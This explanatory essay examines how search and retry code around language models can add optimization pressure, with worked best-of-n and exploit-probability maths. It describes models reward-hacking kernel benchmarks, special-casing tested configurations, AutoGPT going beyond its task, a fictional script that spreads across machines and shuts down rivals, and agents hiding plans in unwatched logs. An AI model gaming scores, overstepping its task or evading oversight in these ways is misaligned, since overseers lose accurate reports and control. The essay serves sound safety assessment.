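# Search and planning code around language models as a source of dangerous optimization

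## What a scaffold is and where it can optimize

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. A bare model answers one prompt and stops. It has no loop and no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's developer glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Coding assistants and other AI agents therefore wrap the model in ordinary software that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls, stores the results and determines what happens next. This software is called the scaffold, or "harness" in many product names.

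Some scaffolds call the model many times on the same task, score each answer and keep the best one. The scaffold's code, not the model's weights, carries out this search for a high-scoring answer, so a safety test that prompts the model alone doesn't run it.

Writers define "scaffold" differently. Some use it for what developers assemble before a run and use "harness" for the software that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for both, since the running system keeps rebuilding the assembled part. *SIA* (2026) also treats the words as equivalent, and counts as scaffold every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. A survey by Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) uses a narrower definition, which excludes methods that sample many answers and search among them, because the model calls in those methods do not expect a response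 from a tool. Readers of a safety document need to know which definition it uses, because the narrow one leaves out the code that searches.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: the observations the model receives, the management of its context, the control loop, the actions it can take, the store of past results, and verification. The model proposes next steps, and the harness determines what the model sees and which proposals take effect. The control loop, the store and verification matter most for optimization because they determine whether the model gets another call, which earlier answers are kept, and what counts as better.

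Judging which output is better requires a score, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a test suite or a timer. The verifier is the program or model that computes the score or decides pass or fail. For example, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that speeds up kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. Its verifier first compares a kernel's output with a reference on every test input. If the kernel is correct, its score is the geometric mean, over those inputs, of the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's, so a score of 2 means the kernel is on average twice as fast as the baseline.

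People want a program that is fast and also correct on untested inputs, but the score measures only part of that. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a model-written kernel that was supposed to turn negative numbers into zeros. For the known test shapes, it returned its input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times faster. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that does not achieve, or that harms, what the score was meant to measure. Some verifiers measure what people want even less directly. For example, the tree search in *MOSAIC* (2026) uses a predicted performance score for each program.

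### One task under four scaffolds

Suppose a program takes 100 milliseconds and its owner wants a faster version with the same results. (The timings in this example are invented.)

With a single call, the scaffold sends the model the program and the request, and the model returns a rewrite. The rewrite may run in 80 milliseconds or fail to compile, but the scaffold passes it to the owner without testing it. The goal appears only in the prompt, and any optimization happens inside the model as it writes.

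Best-of-n sends the same prompt n times and keeps the answer with the highest score:

```
candidates = [model(prompt) for i in 1..n]
return the candidate with the highest score
```

Say n is 20. Eight rewrites fail the tests and score zero, eleven run in about 80 milliseconds, and one runs in 45, which is the one the owner gets. The calls shared no information and the weights did not change, so the improvement from 80 to 45 milliseconds came from comparing the rewrites. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents. One of them, Agentless, generates 20 patches by default, each in isolation, and then takes a majority vote. Unlike picking the top score, which favours outliers, a vote favours what the model usually writes.

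A search can also build on its earlier winners. The simplest version holds one program at a time and replaces it only when a new one scores higher. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used this keep-the-better rule on graphics-chip programs:

```
best = original program
feedback = verifier's report on best
repeat K times:
    candidate = model(task, best, feedback)
    feedback = verifier's report on candidate
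    if score(candidate) > score(best):
        best = candidate
return best
```

The report includes compiler messages, the speed reached on each test configuration, how close that speed comes to the hardware's limit, and whether the output was correct. Gallego also withheld one configuration from both the loop and the model during the search, and scored only the final program on it. Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" follows the same general pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

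Tree search keeps many programs and can return to any of them. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a compact version built for machine-learning code. Every program is a node with a score, and every edge is an attempt to improve the node above it. In each round, the model writes a new program from a chosen base node and a summary of earlier attempts, the evaluator scores it, the scaffold records it in the tree, and a hard-coded rule picks the next base. Under this rule, the model first writes new drafts until there are enough. It then tries to repair a broken program if one is still within a set number of repair attempts, and otherwise usually makes a single change to the best working program.

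On the example task, the first of three drafts might run in 90 milliseconds, the second might crash, and the third might run in 70. The rule picks the crashed draft, and the model uses the error log to repair it. The repaired program runs in 60 milliseconds, so it becomes the base for the next change. AIDE keeps the 90-millisecond draft, but the rule selects it only if it becomes the best. AIDE also stops making model calls for a program that stays broken past the repair limit. At the end, the code returns the highest-scoring program.

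Other tree searches drop branches differently. Moatless Tools, another agent in Rombaut's sample, gives each node a reward between −100 and +100, passes rewards back up to the node's ancestors, and counts visits so that it also explores neglected branches. DARS-Agent uses a language-model critic instead of a numeric reward to pick among the alternatives at each branch point. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026), a paper on code repair, distinguishes the "proposer", a language model that writes several possible edits, from the "search policy", which picks the one to carry out using only the edits' text and the results so far.

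The rule for dropping branches determines which programs a search can reach. Qu and colleagues' archive keeps every correct kernel, including slow ones. On one problem, the system had a kernel that ran at 9.71 times the baseline's speed. It tried a new design for part of that kernel, and the result ran at only 1.52 times the baseline. A loop that keeps only the faster version would have discarded that attempt. Two steps later, the system combined the new design with its best kernel at that point and reached 13.97 times, and later versions reached 27.36. On 75 of their 235 problems, the search reached its final best kernel by building at least once on a kernel more than 10% slower than the best one known at the time.

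A retry loop sends failed attempts back to the model with the errors they produced. In Aider, which is also in Rombaut's sample, the scaffold runs a code checker and the tests after each edit. If either fails, it sends the error output to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds. On the example task, the first rewrite crashes, the second gives wrong results, and the third passes and runs in 85 milliseconds. The loop stops there, although a fourth might have run in 50. A pass/fail check is a score with two values, so a retry loop does select for rewrites that pass, but it doesn't look for a better one after that. If the developer adds "at least 1.5 times faster" to the check, the loop also selects for speed, up to that threshold.

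| Scaffold | What proposes | What chooses | Where the goal sits | What flows back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The model, once | Nothing | The prompt | Nothing |
| Best-of-n | The model, n times independently | Code: highest score | The prompt and the score | Nothing |
| Keep-the-better loop | The model, from the current best | Code: replace only on a higher score | The prompt and the score | The current best and the last report |
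| Tree search | The model, from a chosen node | A coded rule, or sometimes a model | The prompt, the score and the choosing rule | The parent program, its errors, often a summary of other attempts |
| Retry loop | The model, after each failure | Code: first answer to pass | The prompt and the check | The failure message |

### Supplying tools and selecting on a score

Many scaffolds never compare two answers. They give the model a compiler, a shell, a timer or a file for notes, and the model decides what to do with them. In nine of Rombaut's 13 agents, the model picks the tools and steers the exploration. Such a scaffold can add a lot of capability, but it adds no selection pressure of its own, meaning that nothing in its code favours high-scoring outputs over what the model would usually produce. Only a scaffold that selects on a score adds that pressure. By the same test, a memory store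 selects if it returns only the top five results, but just supplies information if it returns everything.

A scaffold that searches can differ very little in code from one that doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran the same coding agents under several outer loops. Two of these, "Linear" and "Autoresearch" (named after Karpathy's system), refine one program step by step, but Linear returns the last version and Autoresearch returns the version with the best score on the visible tests. In Moatless Tools, either a plain loop or a tree search can drive the component that carries out each step, without any change to that component. Whether a product searches may therefore depend on a configuration setting, so an assessor needs the deployed system's settings as well as its design.

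Optimization does not stop when the scaffold leaves it out. Chen and colleagues gave a general-purpose agent access to the hardware and a goal (a correct kernel at least 1.2 times faster than the reference) with no search code and no ready-made tests. The model wrote its own tests and timing code and iterated. Its kernels beat human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations. When the same model worked inside their reproduction of a specialised kernel-writing harness, the results on single input shapes were slightly worse, at 0.95 times the speed. Here the model ran the search, so a test that gives it the same tools and enough time has a fair chance of exposing how it searches. (Whether training has made the model a learned optimizer, one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, is a separate matter.)

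In Qu and colleagues' system, a language model reads the archive, picks the parent kernel and writes the direction for the next attempt, while the archive, timer and correctness checks are outside the model. The team compared this controller with a hand-coded tree search on 38 problems. Given equal time, the controller did better on 35. Given an equal number of attempts, it did better on only 15, so its picks were no better than the coded rule's. Its advantage at equal time came from making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. The comparison used an early version of the system and one run per arm, which is thin evidence for a general rule. An assessor should still class this as a selecting scaffold, because the external score determines which kernel is best.

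### What a test of the weights can miss

Simple arithmetic suggests that safety work that examines only the weights can miss optimization done by the code around them. Suppose a model is asked to rewrite a program to run faster, and one rewrite in 500 skips the real computation and returns stored answers for the test inputs. An evaluator who reads 20 answers from the bare model has about a 4% chance of seeing such a rewrite. A best-of-500 loop using the same weights has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one, and will return it if it passes the verifier, because it is also the fastest program. Loops that build on earlier winners widen the gap, since their later prompts contain programs that no single-call test included.

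Gallego's experiment shows something close to this in practice. Three frontier models wrote programs under the keep-the-better rule, and Gallego asked none of them to cheat. Of 53 programs that improved on the tested configurations, 37 carried the gain over to the held-out one and 16 did not. In nine of those 16, the model had tuned the program to the tested configurations, mostly with special branches for them, and left other configurations slow. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces the gaming. That seems too strong, because one model described its special branch as being for "the benchmark case", so some of the bias toward the tested configurations was already in the proposals before selection.

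There is a limit on the other side too. A loop can return only what the model proposes, so evidence that a model never writes a certain kind of output, even when prompted with earlier winners, would still count for something inside a search. And plenty of scaffolds are modest. For most applications a simple one captures most of the value, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, which also warns that scaffolds using more computation can do worse because they press harder on the gap between the metric and what people want. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states the practical consequence: to evaluate an agent is to evaluate the harness and the model together. How much a result for the bare model is worth then depends on the particular loop, and an assessor can work that out in this order:

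1. Find every point where the scaffold compares answers, and establish whether a person wrote the search rule or training produced it. If nothing compares answers, what remains is to test the model with its tools.
2. Measure how hard the loop selects, starting with how many candidates it scores for each one it keeps.
3. Measure how much capability the scaffold adds over the bare model. Sometimes the answer is very little.
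4. Run the winning outputs through held-out tests to see whether the gains are real.
5. Where they are not, vary the model and the loop separately to learn which of them produced the problem.
6. Only then decide how far the safety result for the bare model reaches.
7. Repair the score where the search exploited it, and repeat the measurements when the scaffold changes, which can happen often if models write the scaffold.

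## Whether hand-written search is safer than learned search

A search rule in a scaffold is ordinary code, so an assessor can read it, see what it maximizes and cap how long it runs. An assessor can do none of this with a search that training has produced inside a model's weights, which is a reason to prefer hand-written search. But this reason applies only to the search rule. A search also needs a score to maximize and a source of candidates, and most of the disagreement is about those.

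*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) drew attention to search inside trained models. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented in the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer. By this definition, a best-of-n loop and a tree search are both optimizers, since their code contains an explicit score and uses it to compare candidates.

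Training is an optimizer too, because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on a training objective. It may sometimes find weights that run their own search, with an objective that nobody wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, in training mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward in those mazes as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture.

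"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls the gap between the training objective and the learned one the inner alignment problem, and the gap between the training objective and what the programmers wanted the outer alignment problem. A hand-written search rule has no inner gap, because it maximizes the score its author gave it, but the outer gap is no smaller. The paper also states that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimizers, and that without a precise definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one.

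### Where the optimizing effort goes

Training can do the optimizing in advance, by tuning habits that work, or it can produce a model that works each case out as it comes up. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this trade-off. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining possibilities in half. Suppose a system will face N situations, and each needs a completely different strategy. Training has P bits to spend. Producing a model that can apply x bits of its own search to any situation costs f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning habits, and training has to spread them over all N situations. The model's own search suffers no such dilution, since all x bits go to the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

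```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

bits, and the model assumes that training favours the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search uses 50 of them, so training can produce at most 20 bits of search. Pure search then gives every situation 20 bits, however many situations there are. Pure habit divides the 1,000 bits among the situations, so each gets 100 bits if there are 10 situations and 1 bit if there are 1,000. The two are equal at 50 situations, which is also the number of bits of P that each bit of search uses. If each further bit of search uses more of P than the last, the best x is where the next bit uses N, or f′(x) = N, so more varied work favours more learned search.

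Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that the strategies have nothing in common, but much of what works on one program works on the next, so the effective N is smaller than the number of tasks. Another is that the effort needed to produce a searcher does not depend on N.

Hubinger and colleagues base their suggestion about hard-coded search on chess, Go and shogi. Tuned heuristics were not enough for these games, and the best programs of 2019 combined learned judgement with a hand-written Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search records how well each line of play turned out and tries the promising ones more often, much as Moatless Tools does with code edits. They reason that the stronger the built-in search is, the less searching the learned part needs to do, so hard-coded search might make a learned optimizer less useful and therefore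 less likely.

That is plausible, but the toy model does not imply it. If a programmer supplies h extra bits of search for every situation, the total becomes (P − f(x)) / N + x + h, which is largest at the same x as before. The suggestion needs the further premise that more optimization stops being worth having past some point. That may be true of a task with a pass mark, but it may not be true of a contest to write the fastest possible program.

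Timing is a bigger problem for anyone assessing a scaffold. Hubinger and colleagues discuss what training will produce when the search is already part of the system. A developer who puts a tree search around a finished language model changes none of its weights. If training has already made the model a learned optimizer, one search now runs inside the other. An assessor should count hard-coded search as possibly discouraging learned search only if the developer trained the model with the hard-coded search in place.

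### What the hard-coded search maximizes

Chess makes hand-written search look good because its rules define exactly what winning is, but nobody has such a rule for a good program or a good business plan. Hubinger and colleagues propose training a model solely to predict the training reward, and having a hand-written search choose whatever that model rates highest. The programmer would then know which component holds the objective and could train it directly, instead of having to find the objective among the weights of a learned searcher. Training would also reward accurate predictions even when a wrong one would lead to good behaviour.

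They then concede the main weakness, which is that many predictors can fit the training data equally well but differ outside it. In the maze, a predictor trained only on red doors may have learned to predict reward for anything red. A bug-free planner will then steer to the red furniture. This is the original failure again, but it is now in the score, where an assessor at least knows to look for it.

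Searching harder can make an imperfect score less reliable, because the search favors the highest-rated candidates, including those for which the predictor had little to learn from. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers the extreme case, a search across all possible future worlds for the one that people would like best on inspection. At some point, the search would find "siren worlds", which look irresistible but hide terrible things. The essay also raises a counterargument that really good worlds should be more common, since a siren world needs both the bad things and the means to conceal them. That argument is less reassuring for software, where a program that returns stored answers for the test inputs is often simpler than one that does the computation.

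The suggestion therefore assumes that the objective stays correct for candidates unlike any that people had in mind when they wrote or trained it. A timer with a test suite rarely meets that standard, and a learned predictor of performance, like the one in the *MOSAIC* tree search, is even less likely to meet it.

### Whether failed attempts count

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objected that Hubinger and colleagues' definition leaves out much of what people mean by optimization. Demski divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, learns how good each one is, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process follows a single path, where every decision matters and changes what is possible afterwards. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course but cannot go back and try another approach. Thermostats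 and plants are also controllers, though they don't compare options, and plants achieve complicated things.

The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A chess program is a controller because it has one real game to play, but it chooses each move by examining many possible games in its model. The search can be only as good as that model, and how well a move works depends on the real game. Demski says that mixing up search and control looks like confusing a map with the territory.

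With scaffolds, the practical difference between search and control is whether discarded attempts have lasting effects. If best-of-n rewrites a program 20 times in a sealed test environment, the 19 rejected rewrites have no effect outside it. If a retry loop sends emails or changes a live database until its check passes, the effects of every failed attempt remain. The two loops may share the same code. Demski makes a similar point with a gambler choosing among slot machines, which he counts as control. The machines never change, so the gambler can try any of them at any time, as in a search, but can't undo the result of any pull.

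Hand-written search is therefore easiest to defend when it only selects among isolated attempts and logs all of them. It is also easiest to measure in that form, because the assessor can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random from the same pool. The assessor has no such baseline for a controller, because the paths the controller did not take were never run.

Demski points out that a clever search contains a controller, because it has to decide which option to examine next and cannot get back the time it spends on a poor one. In Qu and colleagues' kernel system, a language model makes that decision, so part of the search is learned. An assessor who labels the whole system "hand-written" will overlook the learned part.

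Demski gives no formal definition and ends the essay still somewhat confused about the distinction. Natural selection, for example, is clearly selection, but it tests all its options in the real world. The distinction is more useful for examining each loop than for classifying products.

### Software that searches for solutions

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that an advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore the route, and the program has no reason to trick anybody. A much more capable system could likewise calculate which action would score highest and report the calculation, leaving the action to people. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent.

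The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough search is dangerous whether or not the software acts on what it finds. He wrote that software searching for solutions that meet a user's criterion might find one that meets it in a way the user never intended. He also wrote that a search sophisticated enough to plan its own work might come upon a plan that starts with acquiring more computing power or removing people who could interrupt the search.

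Some of these warnings apply to current scaffolds much more than others. An unintended solution requires only a flawed score, and search loops have already returned many such solutions. A plan to seize resources requires a search that reasons about its own resources, and a loop that draws 20 samples and keeps the fastest does not do that. An engineer can pause that loop and say exactly what the code will do next, even without knowing which program will win. But the engineer cannot predict what each call to the language model will return. If the model also plans the search, the simplicity of the code no longer rules out Bostrom's more alarming case.

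Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting still helps, provided that the score doesn't depend on how people react to the output. Suppose a loop rates business plans by how much money each would make if somebody carried it out. A persuasive plan then has no advantage over an off-putting one. If the loop instead rates plans by what users do after reading them, it will favour persuasive ones, even though it still only gives advice. An assessor should therefore check whether the score includes anybody's reaction to the output.

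Even a tool with no preferences can produce plans that favour using the tool again in particular ways, according to the essay *Tools versus agents*. Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, built a story on much the same idea. Its narrator has made a language model that seems harmless for good reasons. It has no wants and no memory between calls. It can manage perhaps ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time, and it does not know what machine it runs on. Asked for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it answers with a short shell script, which amounts to this:

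```
ideas = model("list ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    program = model("write code that carries out this idea")
    run program
```

The narrator reads the script, understands it and declines to run it. Veedrac then asks what would have happened otherwise. The code might have crashed, or it might only have placed a lot of annoying orders. In the bad version, one call returns a suggestion to measure the time left and pass it on to later calls. To do that, the next call has to rebuild the parent program, and further calls improve the rebuilt one. The programs spread to other machines through a command left in the shell's history. Eventually one branch starts saving its results in a database, becomes better organized than the others and shuts them down. Veedrac writes that the system is evolving "around the model" rather than inside it.

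The argument depends much more on some of these steps than on others. The script runs every suggestion without comparing them, so it has no score and is not a search loop. Selection begins only when the organized branch shuts down its rivals, and by then the story has assumed that short, separate calls can repair one another's errors and coordinate across a network. Veedrac supports this by arguing that any sufficiently smart model would foresee something as obvious as a program failing. The printed script is slight evidence against this. The name it uses for the command that calls the model is a guess, and because a variable is misspelled, every request for code would omit the idea it was supposed to implement.

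One reader objected to the story's starting point, commenting that the narrator had already made a serious mistake by relying on what the model could not do, since a larger model of the same type would foreseeably be unsafe. Veedrac answered that most of the listed limits are differences in kind that training builds in, and that they would not simply disappear with scale. The reader also retold the story as one about a rather incoherent optimizer stumbling into a coherent one, which need not inherit the first one's goals. Veedrac resisted calling the model an optimizer at all, comparing it to a best-fit line on a chart, which is optimal but does not optimize anything.

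The story is useful whichever side of that exchange is right. Several of the model's reassuring limits applied only to a single call, and code outside the model can lift them. A database supplies the memory it lacks, repeated calls supply longer plans, and a shell supplies knowledge of the machine. Assessors therefore have to recheck any claim that "the model cannot do X" with the scaffold attached. However, a test of the bare model would have caught the first step, because the model gave the script in plain text in reply to an ordinary question. The script also did no harm until somebody gave it permission to execute code, and an assessor can check for that permission.

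### Goals and plans as readable text

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, make the most optimistic case for scaffolds in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model inside a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and feeds them to the model when the agent needs to act. Their main example is a simulated town whose residents each have a written backstory and a running record of what they observe. The model rates memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One resident decides to run for office and spends the day asking the neighbours for votes.

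They argue that such agents are easier to align because people can read their goals and plans, and so can detect and disable an agent that plans to seize power. The model's internal workings remain opaque, but we can understand a person's reasons without understanding their neurons.

The other reason is that nobody has to express the goal as a mathematical reward function. Researchers once tried to train a robot to stack a red block on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot learned to flip the red block over. In a boat-racing game, a program that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled, hitting the same ones repeatedly. People can tell a language agent to stack the blocks or win the race, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect the model to use common sense to interpret the instruction as intended. They also expect it to distinguish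 means from ends, so that an agent told to open chests will stop collecting keys once it has enough.

To show how much this could reduce the risk, they start with an estimate of about 10% for the chance that human-level AI, once developed, leads to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. The estimate comes from multiplying four probabilities (0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95). Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second lowers it to about 0.05%. A more modest version, which halves the first and third and reduces the second by a quarter, gives 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 because of the multipliers chosen, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

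The argument about reward functions fails once a loop selects outputs by a numerical score. Suppose an agent is told in plain English to win the boat race, and the loop has it write 200 steering programs and keeps the one that hits the most targets. If any of those programs steers the boat in circles, the loop may well return it. The instruction was fine and the model understood it, but the loop chose the program by its target count. In the blocks example, a flipped red block scores about as well as a stacked one, so the code has no basis for preferring the stack. In both cases, the score acts as the reward function that the language agent was supposed to do without. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reasoning still holds for the kind of scaffold they had in mind, which only supplies tools and memory.

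One of their own safeguards could easily become a search for high-scoring plans. They suggest that a trusted model grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and that a failing grade stop the agent and prompt an investigation of the model. If a developer replaces the investigation with an instruction to write another plan, the result is a retry loop that selects for plans the grader passes. They also mention requiring ten copies of the model to recommend the same plan before the agent acts, which has the opposite effect because it favors plans the model usually proposes.

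The argument from readability holds up better. In Gallego's experiment, one model's own description showed that a special branch was there for the benchmark. But part of the case for trusting the text has become less convincing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the underlying model would have trouble pursuing a secret goal because nobody tells it that its answers drive an agent, and because it would have to leave notes to itself in a memory that people can read. The second reason still has force, but the first does not fit a loop that sends the model its current best program and the verifier's report. They also set aside a finding that models sometimes write reasoning that omits what actually influenced the answer, partly on the ground that a language agent's prompts would not be biased. A prompt that presents the current best program for improvement is hardly neutral. They acknowledge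 that tasks requiring practised skill or experiment might need modules trained by reinforcement learning, which would bring back reward functions.

In *Scaffolded LLMs*, Fowler (2023) accepts that a written goal would solve the boat race and that plain-text communication is an obvious benefit, but raises three objections. The first is that words may not mean the same thing to the model as to human readers. Fowler points to odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, and to the possibility that poisoned training text attaches bad behaviour to innocent-looking phrases. Fowler also spent a few hours looking for such phrases in a simple scaffold and found none that a casual observer would miss. Ordinary vagueness seems the more practical problem, since a readable goal may still not say where to stop. Fowler cites a claim that AutoGPT, an early language agent, was asked only to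 find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes and went on to try to report them to the British tax authority.

Fowler's next objection is that scaffolds can undergo selection that no developer wrote. Many scaffolds are open source, and anyone who can write a prompt can alter one. Programmers copy and extend the versions that impress them, so a scaffold whose reports slightly overstate its own performance would have an advantage, even if nobody intended to deceive. Fowler calls this speculative and offers no measurements. Still, it is a reason to ask where a scaffold came from and what its developers compared when they picked it, because reading a single run will not reveal selection that took place between versions.

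The last objection is that the structure that makes a scaffold easy to inspect also makes it easy to edit. A scaffold keeps its goals, memory and prompts in separate, labelled parts. A model would have to work out what its weights do before it could change itself by editing them, but it could change its scaffold just by rewriting a prompt. Some scaffolds are already designed to rewrite themselves.

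A commenter who agreed with nearly all of this was still fairly optimistic, because other routes to advanced AI looked worse. Fresh calls make it hard for a hidden character to persist, and a scaffold can include separate routines that check each plan for safety before it runs. The same commenter put the chance of failure at a vague 50%. Another exchange under the essay considered an agent with a small database for its memory and read and write access to a larger one meant for logs. The agent might start using the logs as extra memory, where nobody thinks to look for its plans. A reader pointed out that removing the read permission prevents this, but only if someone actually removes it. An assessor relying on readable plans should therefore list every place the model's calls can write to and read back from, and confirm that somebody reads those places too.

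## Measuring selection pressure and choosing how much to search

Once an assessor has found where a scaffold compares answers, they need to know how hard it selects there. For best-of-n, the value of n is usually in the code or the configuration file. The assessor can use n alone to bound how far the winning answers drift from what the bare model usually writes. If they can also estimate how often the model produces some rare answer, they can work out how often that answer will win. They have to measure whether the winning answers are better, because that depends on the score.

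### How far best-of-n moves the output

The simplest way to express selection in bits is to count the candidates. Keeping one out of 16 is 4 bits of selection, and keeping one out of 1,000 is about 10 bits. This count is approximate because sometimes all 16 candidates are poor, and then even the best of them isn't in the top sixteenth of everything the model might write.

Researchers therefore prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each answer has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely best-of-n is to return it than the bare model is. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

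Only an answer's rank matters here. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower, so an answer at u = 0.99 beats 99% of them. The winner ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is how many times as often best-of-n returns an answer of rank u as the bare model does. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, so

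```
KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

For n = 16, this gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.91 nats, so making about 62 times as many calls adds only about 4 nats.

This expression is only an upper bound on the KL, though many papers treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score prefers 1. Best-of-n can at most raise the probability of answering 1 from one half to one, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the loop is unlikely to draw the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for long programs and large for multiple-choice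 questions.

Ties in the score matter too, and a pass/fail check ties nearly everything. Suppose a share s of the model's answers pass, and a retry loop asks until one does. Every passing answer becomes 1/s times as likely, so the KL is ln(1/s). If half the answers pass, that is one bit, however many retries the budget allows. If one in 1,000 passes, it is 6.91 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000. A strict check can therefore select very hard in a loop that looks harmless in the code. (This assumes that the failure messages do not change what the model writes, which is rarely quite true.)

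KL is a poor basis for comparing different kinds of search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement. A change of style raises KL even if it doesn't affect the score, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot but barely raise it. An assessor can use the formula to compare best-of-16 with best-of-1,000, but not with a tree search.

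There is no such formula for loops that build on earlier winners, because the draws are not independent. The assessor can still measure selection directly by scoring a large sample of answers from the bare model and counting how many score at least as high as the loop's winner. If 3 in 3,000 do, the loop has found a one-in-a-thousand answer, which corresponds to about 10 bits of selection. If none do, the true share is probably below one in 1,000, so the figure is probably at least 10 bits.

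### How selection makes a rare answer common

Suppose a fraction p of the model's answers exploit a flaw in the score, and that such an answer always outscores the rest. The loop avoids returning one only if none of its n draws is an exploit. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, so all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and

```
chance of returning the exploit = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An exploit that appears in 0.1% of samples is selected in 1.6% of runs with n = 16 samples, 9.5% with n = 100 and 63% with n = 1,000. When this risk is small, it is close to n times the exploit's frequency, so doubling the samples nearly doubles the risk.

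The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that each has the same chance p of being an exploit. If a loop shows the model its earlier winners, exploits are usually more common than the formula predicts, because one exploit can seed many more. Averaging p over tasks with different exploit rates makes the formula overestimate the risk. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the model exploits one task in 10% of its answers and the other 99 never. Best-of-100 then returns an exploit almost every time on that one task and never on the others, so about 1% of runs return an exploit, compared with the 9.5% the formula predicts. The assessor should estimate p separately for each task.

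The assumption that the exploit always ranks first also matters. If 0.5% of the model's answers are honest and score higher than the exploit, the exploit wins only when the loop draws it and none of those better answers. This happens in 5.8% of runs at n = 100. The figure peaks at 6.7% near n = 180 and drops to 0.4% at n = 1,000, because by then the loop almost always finds a better answer. More search can therefore remove an exploit that some honest answers outscore. Exploits at the very top of the ranking, like the earlier example of a program that returns stored answers, become more likely to win as n grows.

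### Why quality can rise and then fall

Random error in the score does not by itself make extra search harmful. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. True quality then keeps rising as the score rises, at half the rate. Gao and colleagues concluded that a fall in true quality must have some other cause, such as noise of a different shape or a score that goes wrong in the region the search reaches.

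Even a rare exploit can make more search lower the average true quality of the chosen answer. In a simple model, the true quality of honest answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score ranks them perfectly. A fraction p = 1/1,000 of answers are exploits, which have zero true quality but score highest. If best-of-n draws no exploits, the winner's average quality is n/(n + 1). Otherwise, its quality is zero. The average true quality is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

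| n | KL from the bare model, at most (nats) | Runs that return the exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 2.47 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 0.37 |

The peak falls near n = 1/√p. Making the exploit 100 times rarer moves the peak only from about 31 samples to about 316. The winning score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress.

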